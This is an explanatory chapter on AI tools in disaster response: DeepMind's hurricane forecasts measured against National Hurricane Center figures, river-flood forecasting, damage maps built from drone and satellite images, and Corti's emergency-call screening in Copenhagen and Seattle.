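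A learned model also moves forward in steps, but it replaces the equations with a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. To train the network, developers feed in the state of the atmosphere at some past moment, calculate the state six hours later, and compare the result with the actual weather. They adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this across decades of weather. To make a forecast, they feed in today's atmosphere, then use each six-hour output as the input for the next step. Sixty steps produce a fifteen-day forecast.

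The most important model at the NHC comes from Google DeepMind. *WeatherNext* (2026) says the company trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. The storm records matter because the model divides the globe into squares 28 kilometres wide, which blur the narrow ring of violent wind around a hurricane's eye. Google says a 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of its chips. It also says nobody fully understands how the model predicts wind strength so well from such coarse data.

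Because a forecast can go wrong in many ways, forecasters want a range of scenarios, called an ensemble. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the method, describes a network that produces a different plausible future on each run. Its developers trained it with a score that rewards a realistic spread:

score = average distance of the scenarios from the outcome − ½ × average distance between two scenarios drawn at random

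A lower score is better. Suppose a storm's winds reach 100 knots, and a network forecasts two scenarios of 90 and 110. Each is off by 10 knots. Two random draws from these scenarios, which may pick the same one twice, differ by 10 knots on average. Subtracting half that difference from the average error gives a score of 10 − 5 = 5. If both scenarios were 90, the average error would still be 10, but there would be no difference to subtract, so the score would be 10. A network trained to lower this score therefore does worse if it always produces identical scenarios.

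Google ran 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number helps officials who act on low probabilities. An official who evacuates at a 5% chance would be relying on two or three scenarios out of 50, but on about 50 out of 1,000. In Google's own tests, the gain over its previous model was largest at long lead times and where acting costs little compared with the loss it avoids.

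### Why storms suit pattern recognition

Hurricane forecasting is unusually well suited to algorithms that learn patterns from past data. The archive of past storms is long, and outcomes are known within days. Forecasters also agree on how to measure error. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, and intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds.

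Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, the NHC's own assessment, also allow for how difficult a season's storms were. They compare each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Three days ahead, the baseline missed Atlantic storms by an average of 293.6 nautical miles in 2025 and the official forecast by 85.2, which gives a skill of 71%. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.)

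The storm tracks used to score forecasts still involve some judgement. After each storm, NHC staff draw a "best track", a smoothed history that leaves out brief wobbles and can differ from the observed position by five to ten miles. This difference hardly matters for a five-day forecast, but it is a large part of the error at 12 hours, which averaged about 20 miles.

### From many models to one forecast

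The specialists publish the forecast for the noon cycle, Universal Time, at 3 p.m., but the noon run of the main American physical model isn't ready until about 4 p.m. The centre therefore takes the 6 a.m. run and adjusts it so that the storm's predicted position and wind speed at noon match those observed.

Software then combines the models' forecasts. One method is a plain average, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel. HCCA, a more elaborate method, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its usual biases. The specialist compares these combinations with the individual models and the previous official forecast, then decides how much to change the official forecast. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC started using AI models in late June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its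 combinations in 2026. Specialists still judge which models best capture a given storm.

An accurate forecast can depend heavily on judging which models to ignore. As Hurricane Melissa headed for Jamaica in October 2025, the American physical model repeatedly forecast a turn out to sea, with an average five-day error of more than 500 miles, according to Gizmodo. The National Hurricane Center's track forecast from four days before landfall was off by only about 13 miles.

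### Errors in the 2025 season

The table shows the average errors of Atlantic forecasts made at the same times, using figures from Cangialosi and colleagues. Track errors are in nautical miles and intensity errors are in knots (one knot is 1.15 miles per hour).

| | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Intensity, 1 day | Intensity, 3 days | Intensity, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
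| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind (average of its scenarios) | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HCCA (weighted combination) | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| European physical model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| American global physical model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| American regional hurricane model | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |

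The forecasters did not improve on the best model's track forecasts. DeepMind's error was lower than theirs at every lead time up to four days. The NHC assessment says the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast at the shorter lead times, but the gap at three days was 18%. At five days the official forecast was 3% better than DeepMind's, though HCCA beat both. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind led from two days onwards, with a five-day error of 87.3 miles against 111.9 for the official forecast.

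The forecasters did better on intensity than on track. Their official intensity forecast was about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and had the smaller error at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Their track forecast was far more accurate than the physical models in both oceans. Because the forecasters had seen DeepMind's output for much of the season, the official forecast can be treated as the work of a human-algorithm team. The team showed no synergy on track and perhaps a little on intensity.

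These averages come from few storms. The Atlantic comparison includes 103 track forecasts at three days and 59 at five, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm. It is also easier to identify the best model after the hurricane season than during it. DeepMind's model was new in 2025, so a specialist who trusted it completely from the first day would have been taking a risk.

The result has so far held up in a second season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track error at five days was up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. The two were equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than both. Most of this evidence must come from the Pacific, since the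 Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

The NHC's figures suggest that Google's main claim, that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, is roughly right for track if the comparison is with a single physical model. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day track error of 66.5 miles was close to the European physical model's two-day error of 65.2. The gain over HCCA was about half a day. At five days, DeepMind was barely ahead of the European model and behind HCCA. In the eastern Pacific, the gain over the European model was more than a day. This check isn't fully independent, because Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin also co-authored Google's paper on the model, but the errors come from a fixed formula, which leaves little room for favouritism.

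### What the forecasters add

Part of the gap in track accuracy may be deliberate. A model's predicted track can shift east in one run and back west six hours later. If the official forecast did the same, a county might order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Specialists therefore move the forecast gradually until they are sure a shift is real, and Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecast changed less between cycles than any of the leading models or model combinations in the NHC's comparison, which did not include DeepMind's model.

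Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, shows the trade-off between low average error and steady forecasts. DeepMind had the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped about while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. It isn't clear from the published errors how much of the specialists' shortfall comes from this smoothing and how much from unjustified doubts about the model. Judged only by average error, the centre would have done better in 2025 by publishing DeepMind's Atlantic track unedited for the first four days.

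In October 2026, National Hurricane Center specialists shaped their first forecasts of Hurricane Isaias to match DeepMind's, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. NHC director Michael Brennan said the physical models were inconsistent, while the AI models had been steadier from run to run. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but it came ashore near Destin, Florida, as DeepMind had predicted from the start.

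Forecasters who rely on one model still have to decide when to overrule it. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry said of AI models that "We don't know why they might get a forecast right", or why they might get one wrong. A model's track record helps, but it is little guide to the first storm of a new kind, and it applies only to that model. The European weather centre's AI model also beat the official track forecast in 2025 but had no skill in forecasting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

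### Rapid intensification and record storms

A storm that strengthens suddenly just before landfall leaves people little time to react. Meteorologists call it rapid intensification when a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. They are the main reason the NHC missed its target for two-day intensity forecasts, with an average error of 13.7 knots against a goal of 10.

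The centre scores these forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions of rapid intensification by the number of times it was predicted, occurred or both. A forecaster who predicts six of ten episodes and raises three false alarms scores 6/13, or 46%. From 2023 to 2025, the specialists scored higher than the models in both oceans and detected a larger share of the episodes. DeepMind's model was available only for the 2025 season, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people still have the advantage.

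Hurricane Melissa suggests that forecasters and models can work well together. The NHC predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5, the top of the scale, when it was still a Category 1 hurricane with winds of 80 miles per hour, giving Jamaica almost three days' notice. KSL reports that the specialists relied largely on DeepMind's model for this forecast. In Ocean News' *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025), Brennan said that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa beat every model at nearly every lead time. If so, the specialists took the warning from the model and then improved on it. However, Melissa is only one storm, and the NHC chose it as an example of its own success.

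Machine-learning models tend to underestimate the intensity of strong storms, which *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes as a persistent problem. The paper's correction for the European centre's AI model cut the intensity error to about a third of its original size in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it works only on single forecasts, not ensembles. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested two Google models on 2025 storms. One gave the observed track a higher probability than the European physical ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms, but both underestimated wind strength at short and medium lead times.

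Averaging the scenarios adds to the problem. If half of them reach 140 knots and half stay at 80, their average is 110, a speed that occurs in none of them. A forecaster who wants to know how bad a storm could get therefore has to look at the individual scenarios. *FAST-ML* (2026), which presents a rival model that combines machine learning with physics, reports that the model's average peak winds were closer to the observed ones than DeepMind's were in several Atlantic storms.

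Record-breaking storms are even harder to forecast, because the archive contains nothing like them. In a 2025 study, the climate scientists Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every storm of Category 3 or above from the training data of an AI weather model, which then greatly underestimated the strength of Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in other oceans. The danger is therefore greatest when an event has no precedent in any region. Physical models have an advantage here because their equations also hold for record storms, though their grids may be too coarse to show a storm's full strength.

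### The public data behind the forecasts

Learned models still depend on the public weather system. They start from an estimate of the current atmosphere, built from the observations of public satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations. Their training archive also depends on physical models, which weather agencies use to fill the gaps between old measurements. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, made this point in The Straits Times.

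Good observations reduce forecast errors. Between 2021 and 2025, official track forecasts were more accurate at every lead time when US coastal watches or warnings were in force. Cangialosi and colleagues believe this is because more aircraft fly into storms that threaten the coast, which helps both the specialists and the models. A government that cut those flights because AI forecasts had become so good would lose observations that help make those forecasts accurate.

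### Rivers without gauges

Google's Flood Hub, a free website, forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead. Its neural network uses rainfall, temperature and other weather data, along with fixed features of the land such as slope and soil, to calculate how much water a river will carry. A traditional river model usually needs years of local measurements before it works well. Google's network is trained on data from thousands of rivers, so it can estimate the flow of a river that has no gauge, based on how similar rivers have responded to rain.

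In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Google researchers led by Grey Nearing tested a flood-forecasting model using data from 5,680 gauges. They withheld some gauges from training to simulate rivers that had never been measured. For extreme floods, the model's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, the same-day estimates of the European Union's global flood system. That is a large gain in warning time, but Google was testing its own model, and the results varied widely between rivers.

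Flood forecasts are hardest to check independently on rivers without gauges, which is also where they are most needed. Without a gauge, nobody can measure how far the predicted flow was from the actual flow. Satellite images and residents' reports can show whether a field flooded, but often not when the water arrived or how deep it was. A relief agency that wants to release money based on a Flood Hub forecast may have to install a gauge first, or accept a reliability figure calculated from other rivers.

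The forecasts reach people through Google Search, Google Maps and Android notifications, and through governments and aid organisations. Phone alerts don't reach people who have no smartphone or no signal. In the Indian state of Bihar, local volunteers have passed the alerts on in person, so even a largely automated forecast sometimes depends on people to deliver it.

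## Mapping damaged buildings after a disaster

After a storm, responders need to know which buildings are damaged and how badly. Inspectors on foot can take weeks to cover a county. Aerial photographs are faster to collect, but somebody still has to look at them. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that drone teams at recent disasters collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the specialists at the scene could send or study. Their group at Texas A&M University trained an algorithm to make the initial damage assessment from the images.

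### From photographs to a map

A satellite, plane or drone photographs the area. Mapping software stitches the pictures into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude, then lays existing building outlines over it. An algorithm then gives each building a damage class. A person checks the result, and it goes to emergency managers as a map or a list of addresses. Many satellite systems also use a picture from before the disaster, which helps separate new damage from old. The Texas A&M algorithm uses only the later picture. It assigns a class to every pixel inside an outline and adds up the pixels to choose one class for the building.

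Most researchers use the Joint Damage Scale, which comes from *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), a collection of satellite images for training algorithms to map damaged buildings.

| Class | Wind or structural damage | Flood damage |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | None visible | No sign of water |
| Minor | Missing roof tiles, visible cracks | Some water around the building |
| Major | Wall or roof partly collapsed | Water or mud on all sides |
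| Destroyed | Collapsed or gone | Covered by water or mud |

*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that the flood classes describe a building's surroundings. A house on a raised foundation with dry floors can therefore count as damaged because its garden is under water.

### Accuracy in a new disaster

The xBD collection, which contains 850,736 labelled buildings from 19 disasters, became the standard test. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that its test images come from disasters that also appear in the training images. A high score therefore shows that an algorithm can grade other buildings in a disaster it was trained on, but a relief agency needs it to work in a new disaster.

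*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the BRIGHT Challenge, a 2026 contest in which algorithms had to outline every building and class it as intact, damaged or destroyed. The entrants worked from an ordinary photograph taken before the disaster and a radar image taken after it, since radar works at night and through cloud. The organisers first ranked them on new images from the 14 training disasters, then on two 2025 disasters absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

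The algorithms were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an algorithm draws the right outline and names the right class. The best score was 0.513 on the familiar disasters and 0.182 on the new ones. The team that won the first round fell to 0.069 in the second. One likely reason is that the damage differed. The wildfire destroyed about 65% of the buildings in its test area, while the hurricane left most buildings in its area damaged but standing. The teams had a week to adapt their algorithms to the new images, longer than a rescue operation can wait.

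These scores understate what an algorithm can do when it already has the outlines. Manzini and his colleagues tested theirs in that easier setting, training it on six disasters and testing it on 4,092 buildings from four others. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Averaged over the damage classes, the best of eight models scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing.

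Some damage is too small to see at an image's resolution. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested automated damage mapping on free European satellite images with pixels ten metres wide. It worked fairly well for wildfires, floods and tsunamis, which alter large continuous areas. After an earthquake in Mexico damaged small, scattered buildings, the algorithm found no damage, and a person could not have seen it in those images either.

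### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Florida used the Texas A&M system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, apparently the first use of such an algorithm on drone images in a real response. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Members of the research team ran the system remotely and inspected every result before passing it to emergency managers.

The images took much longer to arrive than to analyse. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*, report a delay of about a day each time, mostly because of poor wireless connections. At Dekle Beach, a small coastal community, the drone crew reduced the images' resolution to send them sooner, so each pixel covered 25 centimetres of ground. The algorithm had been trained on images several times sharper, and the researchers judged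 its output invalid and withheld it.

When the team later obtained the full-resolution images and ran the algorithm again, 82.6% of the buildings received a different class. The team also found 46 building outlines that sat beside the houses, and moving them into place changed the class of 39.1% of them, though this is a small sample. These comparisons don't establish which classes were right, but crews shouldn't be sent out on the basis of output that changes this much with image resolution.

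The people who caught the problem had built the algorithm, and Manzini and colleagues accept that they can't supervise every future use. They have since trained 91 practitioners, who asked only one question about how the team had evaluated the model. Most wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing software and routines. This concern is reasonable, because the emergency centre that handled Debby had one mapping specialist, who was soon overwhelmed. But if users who rarely ask about accuracy replace the researchers, a bad map like the one of Dekle Beach is more likely to go unnoticed. The team has not yet measured whether the system improved any decision.

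### When two pictures of a house disagree

All these accuracy scores rely on labels that people assigned by looking at images. The official ground truth is an on-site inspector's finding, but privacy rules often keep those records from researchers. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, therefore tested how much a label depends on the image, using 15,814 buildings that both satellites and drones had photographed after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. People had already labelled the drone images. Another group labelled the satellite images on the same scale without seeing the drone images, and reviewers corrected their mistakes.

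The drone and satellite labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings, even counting a building as agreed if any of its satellite pictures matched the drone label. The figure was 32% when the drone label was compared only with the label from the satellite picture closest in date. Two satellite pictures of the same building received different labels only 7.4% of the time, so careless labelling explains little of the disagreement.

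Satellite labels were usually milder than drone labels. Among buildings with major damage in the drone images, more than twice as many received a milder satellite label as received the same one. The two sets had nearly the same number of "destroyed" buildings, though not necessarily the same buildings. Maps of destroyed buildings are probably more reliable than maps of partial damage.

Labels based on drone images can be wrong too, even though the images are about ten times sharper, because floodwater can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof intact. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of visits. People mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. An algorithm trained on such labels would learn to repeat these human errors.

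Manzini and colleagues found only two earlier comparisons of automated damage maps with inspections on the ground. In the larger one, Microsoft researchers checked their satellite map of a 2023 tornado in Mississippi against 830 inspections. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranked damaged buildings above undamaged ones, was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how they converted the inspectors' categories. The result is encouraging, but it covers one town and tests only whether the map could tell damaged buildings from undamaged ones.

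### A map of 10,000 buildings

Suppose a disaster destroys 5% of a city's 10,000 buildings, and an algorithm maps the destroyed buildings with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked as destroyed** | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| **Not marked** | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 875 marks are correct, a positive predictive value of 46%. The map's F1 score for destroyed buildings is 0.58, close to the drone model's average of 0.554, so the example is not too pessimistic.

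The map is good enough for choosing which streets to search first. A crew that visits the 875 marked buildings will reach 400 destroyed ones, while a crew choosing buildings at random would need about 8,000 visits to reach as many. A wasted visit takes a few minutes, and the crew sees the mistake on arrival. Whole streets are also easier to judge than single houses. On an undamaged street of 20 houses, the algorithm would mark about one by mistake. A street with eight marks has therefore almost certainly been hit, unless a shared fault such as misplaced outlines caused them all.

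But about one in 90 of the unmarked buildings is also destroyed. If people may be trapped inside, crews can't stop searching after they check the marked buildings. Practitioners who tried a similar tool for roads in Florida inspected reported damage at once but largely ignored labels that said a road was clear, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). They would soon discover a false alarm but might not notice damage the tool had missed.

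The map is a poor basis for refusing claims. Suppose the owners of all 500 destroyed houses ask for compensation, and so do the owners of 100 houses that are still standing. The map leaves 100 of the destroyed houses and 95 of the standing ones unmarked. An insurer that refused every claim for an unmarked house would be wrong in 100 of 195 cases, and a fifth of the families who had lost their homes would get nothing.

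The same map would be much safer for approving claims. Of the 600 claims, 405 are for marked buildings, and 400 of those are genuine. The insurer could pay all 405 automatically and inspect the other 195. The accuracy of approvals depends on who applies, though. If quick payment encouraged every owner in the city to claim, only 46% of the automatic payments would go to owners of destroyed houses.

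### Cash after Hurricane Helene

The charity GiveDirectly, which gives money to people in poverty, uses damage maps to decide whom to invite to enrol. Fortune (2024) describes how it did this after Hurricane Helene. A Google tool, SKAI, compared aerial images from before and after the storm, and a second tool combined the damage with data on poverty. Propel, an app for managing food benefits, invited its users in the selected areas to enrol. Communications of the ACM reports that people train SKAI by labelling hundreds of buildings in the disaster area, so the algorithm doesn't have to rely entirely on data from past disasters.

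In North Carolina, GiveDirectly paid $1,000 each to 1,462 households between October and December 2024. *Cash as Recovery*, an independent evaluation (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025), reports that adults qualified if they used Propel and lived in a census block group (usually 600 to 3,000 people) that GiveDirectly had classed as "high damage". The first payments went out about four weeks after the storm. After two hurricanes in 2017, GiveDirectly enrolled people in person and needed seven months to find and pay 6,363 recipients.

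An imperfect map can still be used to compare areas. With the error rates from the 10,000-building example, the map would mark about 35 houses in an area of 400 where 20 were destroyed, and about 110 in an area of the same size where 120 were destroyed. Both counts are wrong, but they rank the areas correctly. When aid is allocated by area, however, a family with a ruined house in a lightly damaged area receives no invitation, while a neighbour a few streets away with an undamaged house may get $1,000. How much damage counts as "high", and how to weigh it against poverty, are value judgements.

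The first round went mainly to Buncombe County, which includes Asheville. To give hard-hit rural areas fairer access, GiveDirectly opened enrolment for a second round in June 2025 to Propel users throughout five rural counties, and paid $2,200 each to 639 households. People had to correct the distribution that the original rules produced, though this doesn't prove that the damage map was wrong, since a Buncombe charity was one of the main funders of the first round.

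GiveDirectly's *From lifesaving to stabilizing* (2026) reported that nearly all recipients were satisfied. But recipients' answers can't show how many equally damaged households the map left out, and none of the evaluation's five research questions concerned the map's accuracy. In its *Responsible AI ML Framework* (2024), GiveDirectly promises other ways of assessing people "where possible", which matters most to families the images missed.

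### The 2026 flood in Nepal

On 26 August 2026, a glacier collapse in northern Nepal sent water, ice and rubble nearly 100 kilometres downstream. The European Space Agency's *Nepal flash flood imaged by satellites* (2026) reports hundreds of deaths and thousands of people missing. A satellite photographed the area about two hours after the collapse, and international mapping services began supplying images to responders.

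Niraj Bhusal, an engineer at the finance ministry, built a disaster portal alone, according to The Kathmandu Post's *How an IT engineer used AI to aid Nepal’s flood response* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the portal matched public reports of missing people with official lists of the dead and injured, and mapped damaged buildings from open satellite images. The portal became widely used, but the newspaper's account gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention anyone checking the building map. If the images were as coarse as the free European ones, the map could have shown which settlements the flood had swept away, but probably not which remaining houses were safe to enter.

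Better maps were also of limited use to rescuers who lacked equipment. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s high-tech disaster response meets low-tech reality* (2026) reports that agencies had drones, digital maps and AI, but soldiers searched a hydroelectric tunnel for trapped workers by the light of their phones.

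## Screening emergency calls

Emergency calls often reach a dispatch centre before anyone has photographed the damage, so the dispatcher has to work out from what the caller says what is wrong, how urgent it is and whom to send. As with damage maps, a program can help direct limited crews to the most likely cases. Errors in screening calls can be harder to notice, because a dispatcher who wrongly judges a patient to be stable may never hear what happened next, whereas a search crew sees on arrival that a marked house is intact.

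This judgement is most urgent in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood and the patient dies within minutes unless somebody starts chest compressions. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) while the ambulance is on its way. Cardiac arrest is difficult to recognise by phone, partly because the patient may still gasp, and callers can mistake that for breathing.

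### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software from the Danish company Corti could help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrests. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019 at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, whose dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. For every second of a call, the software calculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. Once that probability passed a preset level, the software could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

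The researchers randomised only the calls that the program flagged. The dispatcher saw the alert on about half of them, and on the rest the software recorded the alert but hid it. The researchers then looked up each call in the national register of cardiac arrests to check whether the program had been right.

The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but overloaded servers kept the program from processing a quarter of them. On the 169,049 calls it did process, it detected more arrests than the dispatchers and raised many more false alarms:

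| | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The dispatchers' figures include calls on which they saw an alert, so they don't purely measure people working alone.

Only 1,110 of the calls (0.7%) concerned a cardiac arrest in the register, so most alerts were false despite the high specificity. The program correctly flagged about 940 arrests and raised roughly 4,400 false alerts.

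The trial mainly tested whether dispatchers recognised more cardiac arrests when they could see the alerts. Of the 5,242 randomised calls, the researchers analysed the 654 that met their criteria and concerned a confirmed arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Not recognised | 22 | 32 |
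| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. For recognition, the P value was .15, so if the alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance in about 15% of such trials. The alerts also did not help dispatchers recognise arrests faster. The program flagged an arrest about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised it, and that delay was almost the same whether or not the dispatcher could see the alert.

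### Did the dispatchers ignore the program?

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not having trained the dispatchers more. This would be under-reliance, and the trial contains clear instances. On 22 calls, the program correctly displayed an alert but the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. However, those calls were only 7% of the arrests in the alert group. The alerts may also have helped on some other calls, but too few for a trial of this size to show it.

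The researchers planned for a gain of 10 percentage points because their earlier study had found a gap of that size between the program and the dispatchers across all cardiac arrests. The trial, however, included only arrests that the program had flagged, which were probably easier for people to recognise too. Dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points.

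With 654 calls, the trial would almost certainly have detected a gain close to that maximum, but it was much less able to detect a moderate one. If the alerts had helped dispatchers recognize half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, the gain would have been nearly 5 points. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect that gain about one time in three. It would fail to detect a true gain of 2.6 points, the difference it observed, more than three times in four.

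The counts give a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. At the upper end, the alerts would have prevented about 70% of the misses. The result for speed is similarly imprecise, since the interval extends about 15 seconds in either direction and the alerts could have saved at most 20 seconds. Dispatchers clearly did not follow every alert, but the trial can't establish that the alerts had no effect.

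The researchers excluded all 4,283 false alerts after randomisation. This does not bias the comparison of recognition rates, since showing an alert can't change whether the patient's heart had stopped. But it means that the main result, 93.1% recognition compared with 90.5%, can't show whether visible alerts also led dispatchers to see cardiac arrests where there were none.

True and false alerts looked the same to dispatchers. A dispatcher who had seen four false alerts for every true one had good reason to finish asking about the patient's breathing before sending a doctor. The 20 seconds between alert and recognition could reflect distrust of the alert or the time it takes to ask a question and get an answer. To find out which, researchers would need to compare how dispatchers responded to true and false alerts with how they handled the same kinds of call when the alert was hidden. Blomberg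 and colleagues report responses to false alerts only for the shown-alert and hidden-alert groups combined.

The researchers also note that the study may have underestimated how useful the alerts were, because the same dispatchers took calls in both groups. A dispatcher who learned something from an alert could have applied it to a later call where the alert was hidden.

### Fifty-four arrests and 1,519 emergency responses

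If dispatchers in the trial had acted on every alert, they would have recognised another 54 cardiac arrests, 22 missed in the group with alerts and 32 in the group without. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The arrests come from the 654 analysed calls and the extra responses from the excluded false alerts, but the figures are comparable because both cover the two groups in the same 5,242 randomised calls.

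Only 54 of those 1,573 calls, or 3.4%, concerned an arrest. This is far below the program's positive predictive value of 17.8%, because most of its correct alerts concerned arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. About two-thirds of its false alerts also made no difference, because the patient had already received a full response. Dispatchers presumably also send one to people who are gravely ill for other reasons. The 3.4% is the relevant figure for an ambulance service that wants to know what obeying the alerts would add.

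Whether 3.4% is high enough for dispatchers to follow all the alerts depends on the action threshold. It is too low for the 5% threshold from the evacuation example, which allows up to 19 unnecessary actions for each necessary one, but high enough for a 3% threshold, which allows up to 32.

Part of this dispute is about facts. The 1,519 responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, or about three a day. That might delay nobody in a city with spare crews, but where every crew is out, each extra response makes another patient wait. Recognising an arrest also doesn't always save a life. If recognition during the call raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, the 54 recognitions would save two or three lives, with more than 500 unnecessary responses for each life saved.

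Even with better data on survival and delays, two ambulance chiefs could choose differently, as the manager and the councillor did over the evacuation. One might accept hundreds of short delays to save one life. The other might object that the pain of those who wait, including the elderly woman on the floor with a broken hip, counts too. The program's alert setting already reflects one such value judgement, since a higher setting would produce fewer false alerts but also detect fewer arrests.

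The trial's protocol also tied the alert to a resource-intensive response. A dispatcher who sees an alert could instead ask again whether the patient is breathing normally. This takes a few seconds and ties up no ambulance, so a 3.4% chance of cardiac arrest is enough to justify it, even where it isn't enough to justify sending a doctor.

### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle uses Corti's software to identify callers who may not need an ambulance right away, whereas in Copenhagen its alerts prompted dispatchers to send more help. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, a Seattle Times investigation, that the city's fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019 and first used the AI to check the quality of finished calls. Since December 2023, the software has analysed every 911 medical call as it happens. When a call looks minor,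 the software prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas.

The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. When the line opened, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected it could transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. The case for the line is sound, because a crew driving a patient with a sore throat to hospital can't attend a stroke.

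Over-reliance is the more dangerous mistake in Seattle, where a dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt may leave a seriously ill person waiting. In Copenhagen, following a wrong alert wasted an ambulance's time. Seattle's contract adds to the danger because the city exempted ambulances ordered through the nurse line from its response-time standards and stopped tracking how long they take. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours for one and was later found dead in her apartment. The AI had no part in her case because the live prompts began the following year, but callers it helps to divert now enter the same system.

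The department's main defence is that a trained dispatcher makes every decision, and Corti says the same. Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The Copenhagen result gives this defence some support, since dispatchers there clearly felt free to disregard the program.

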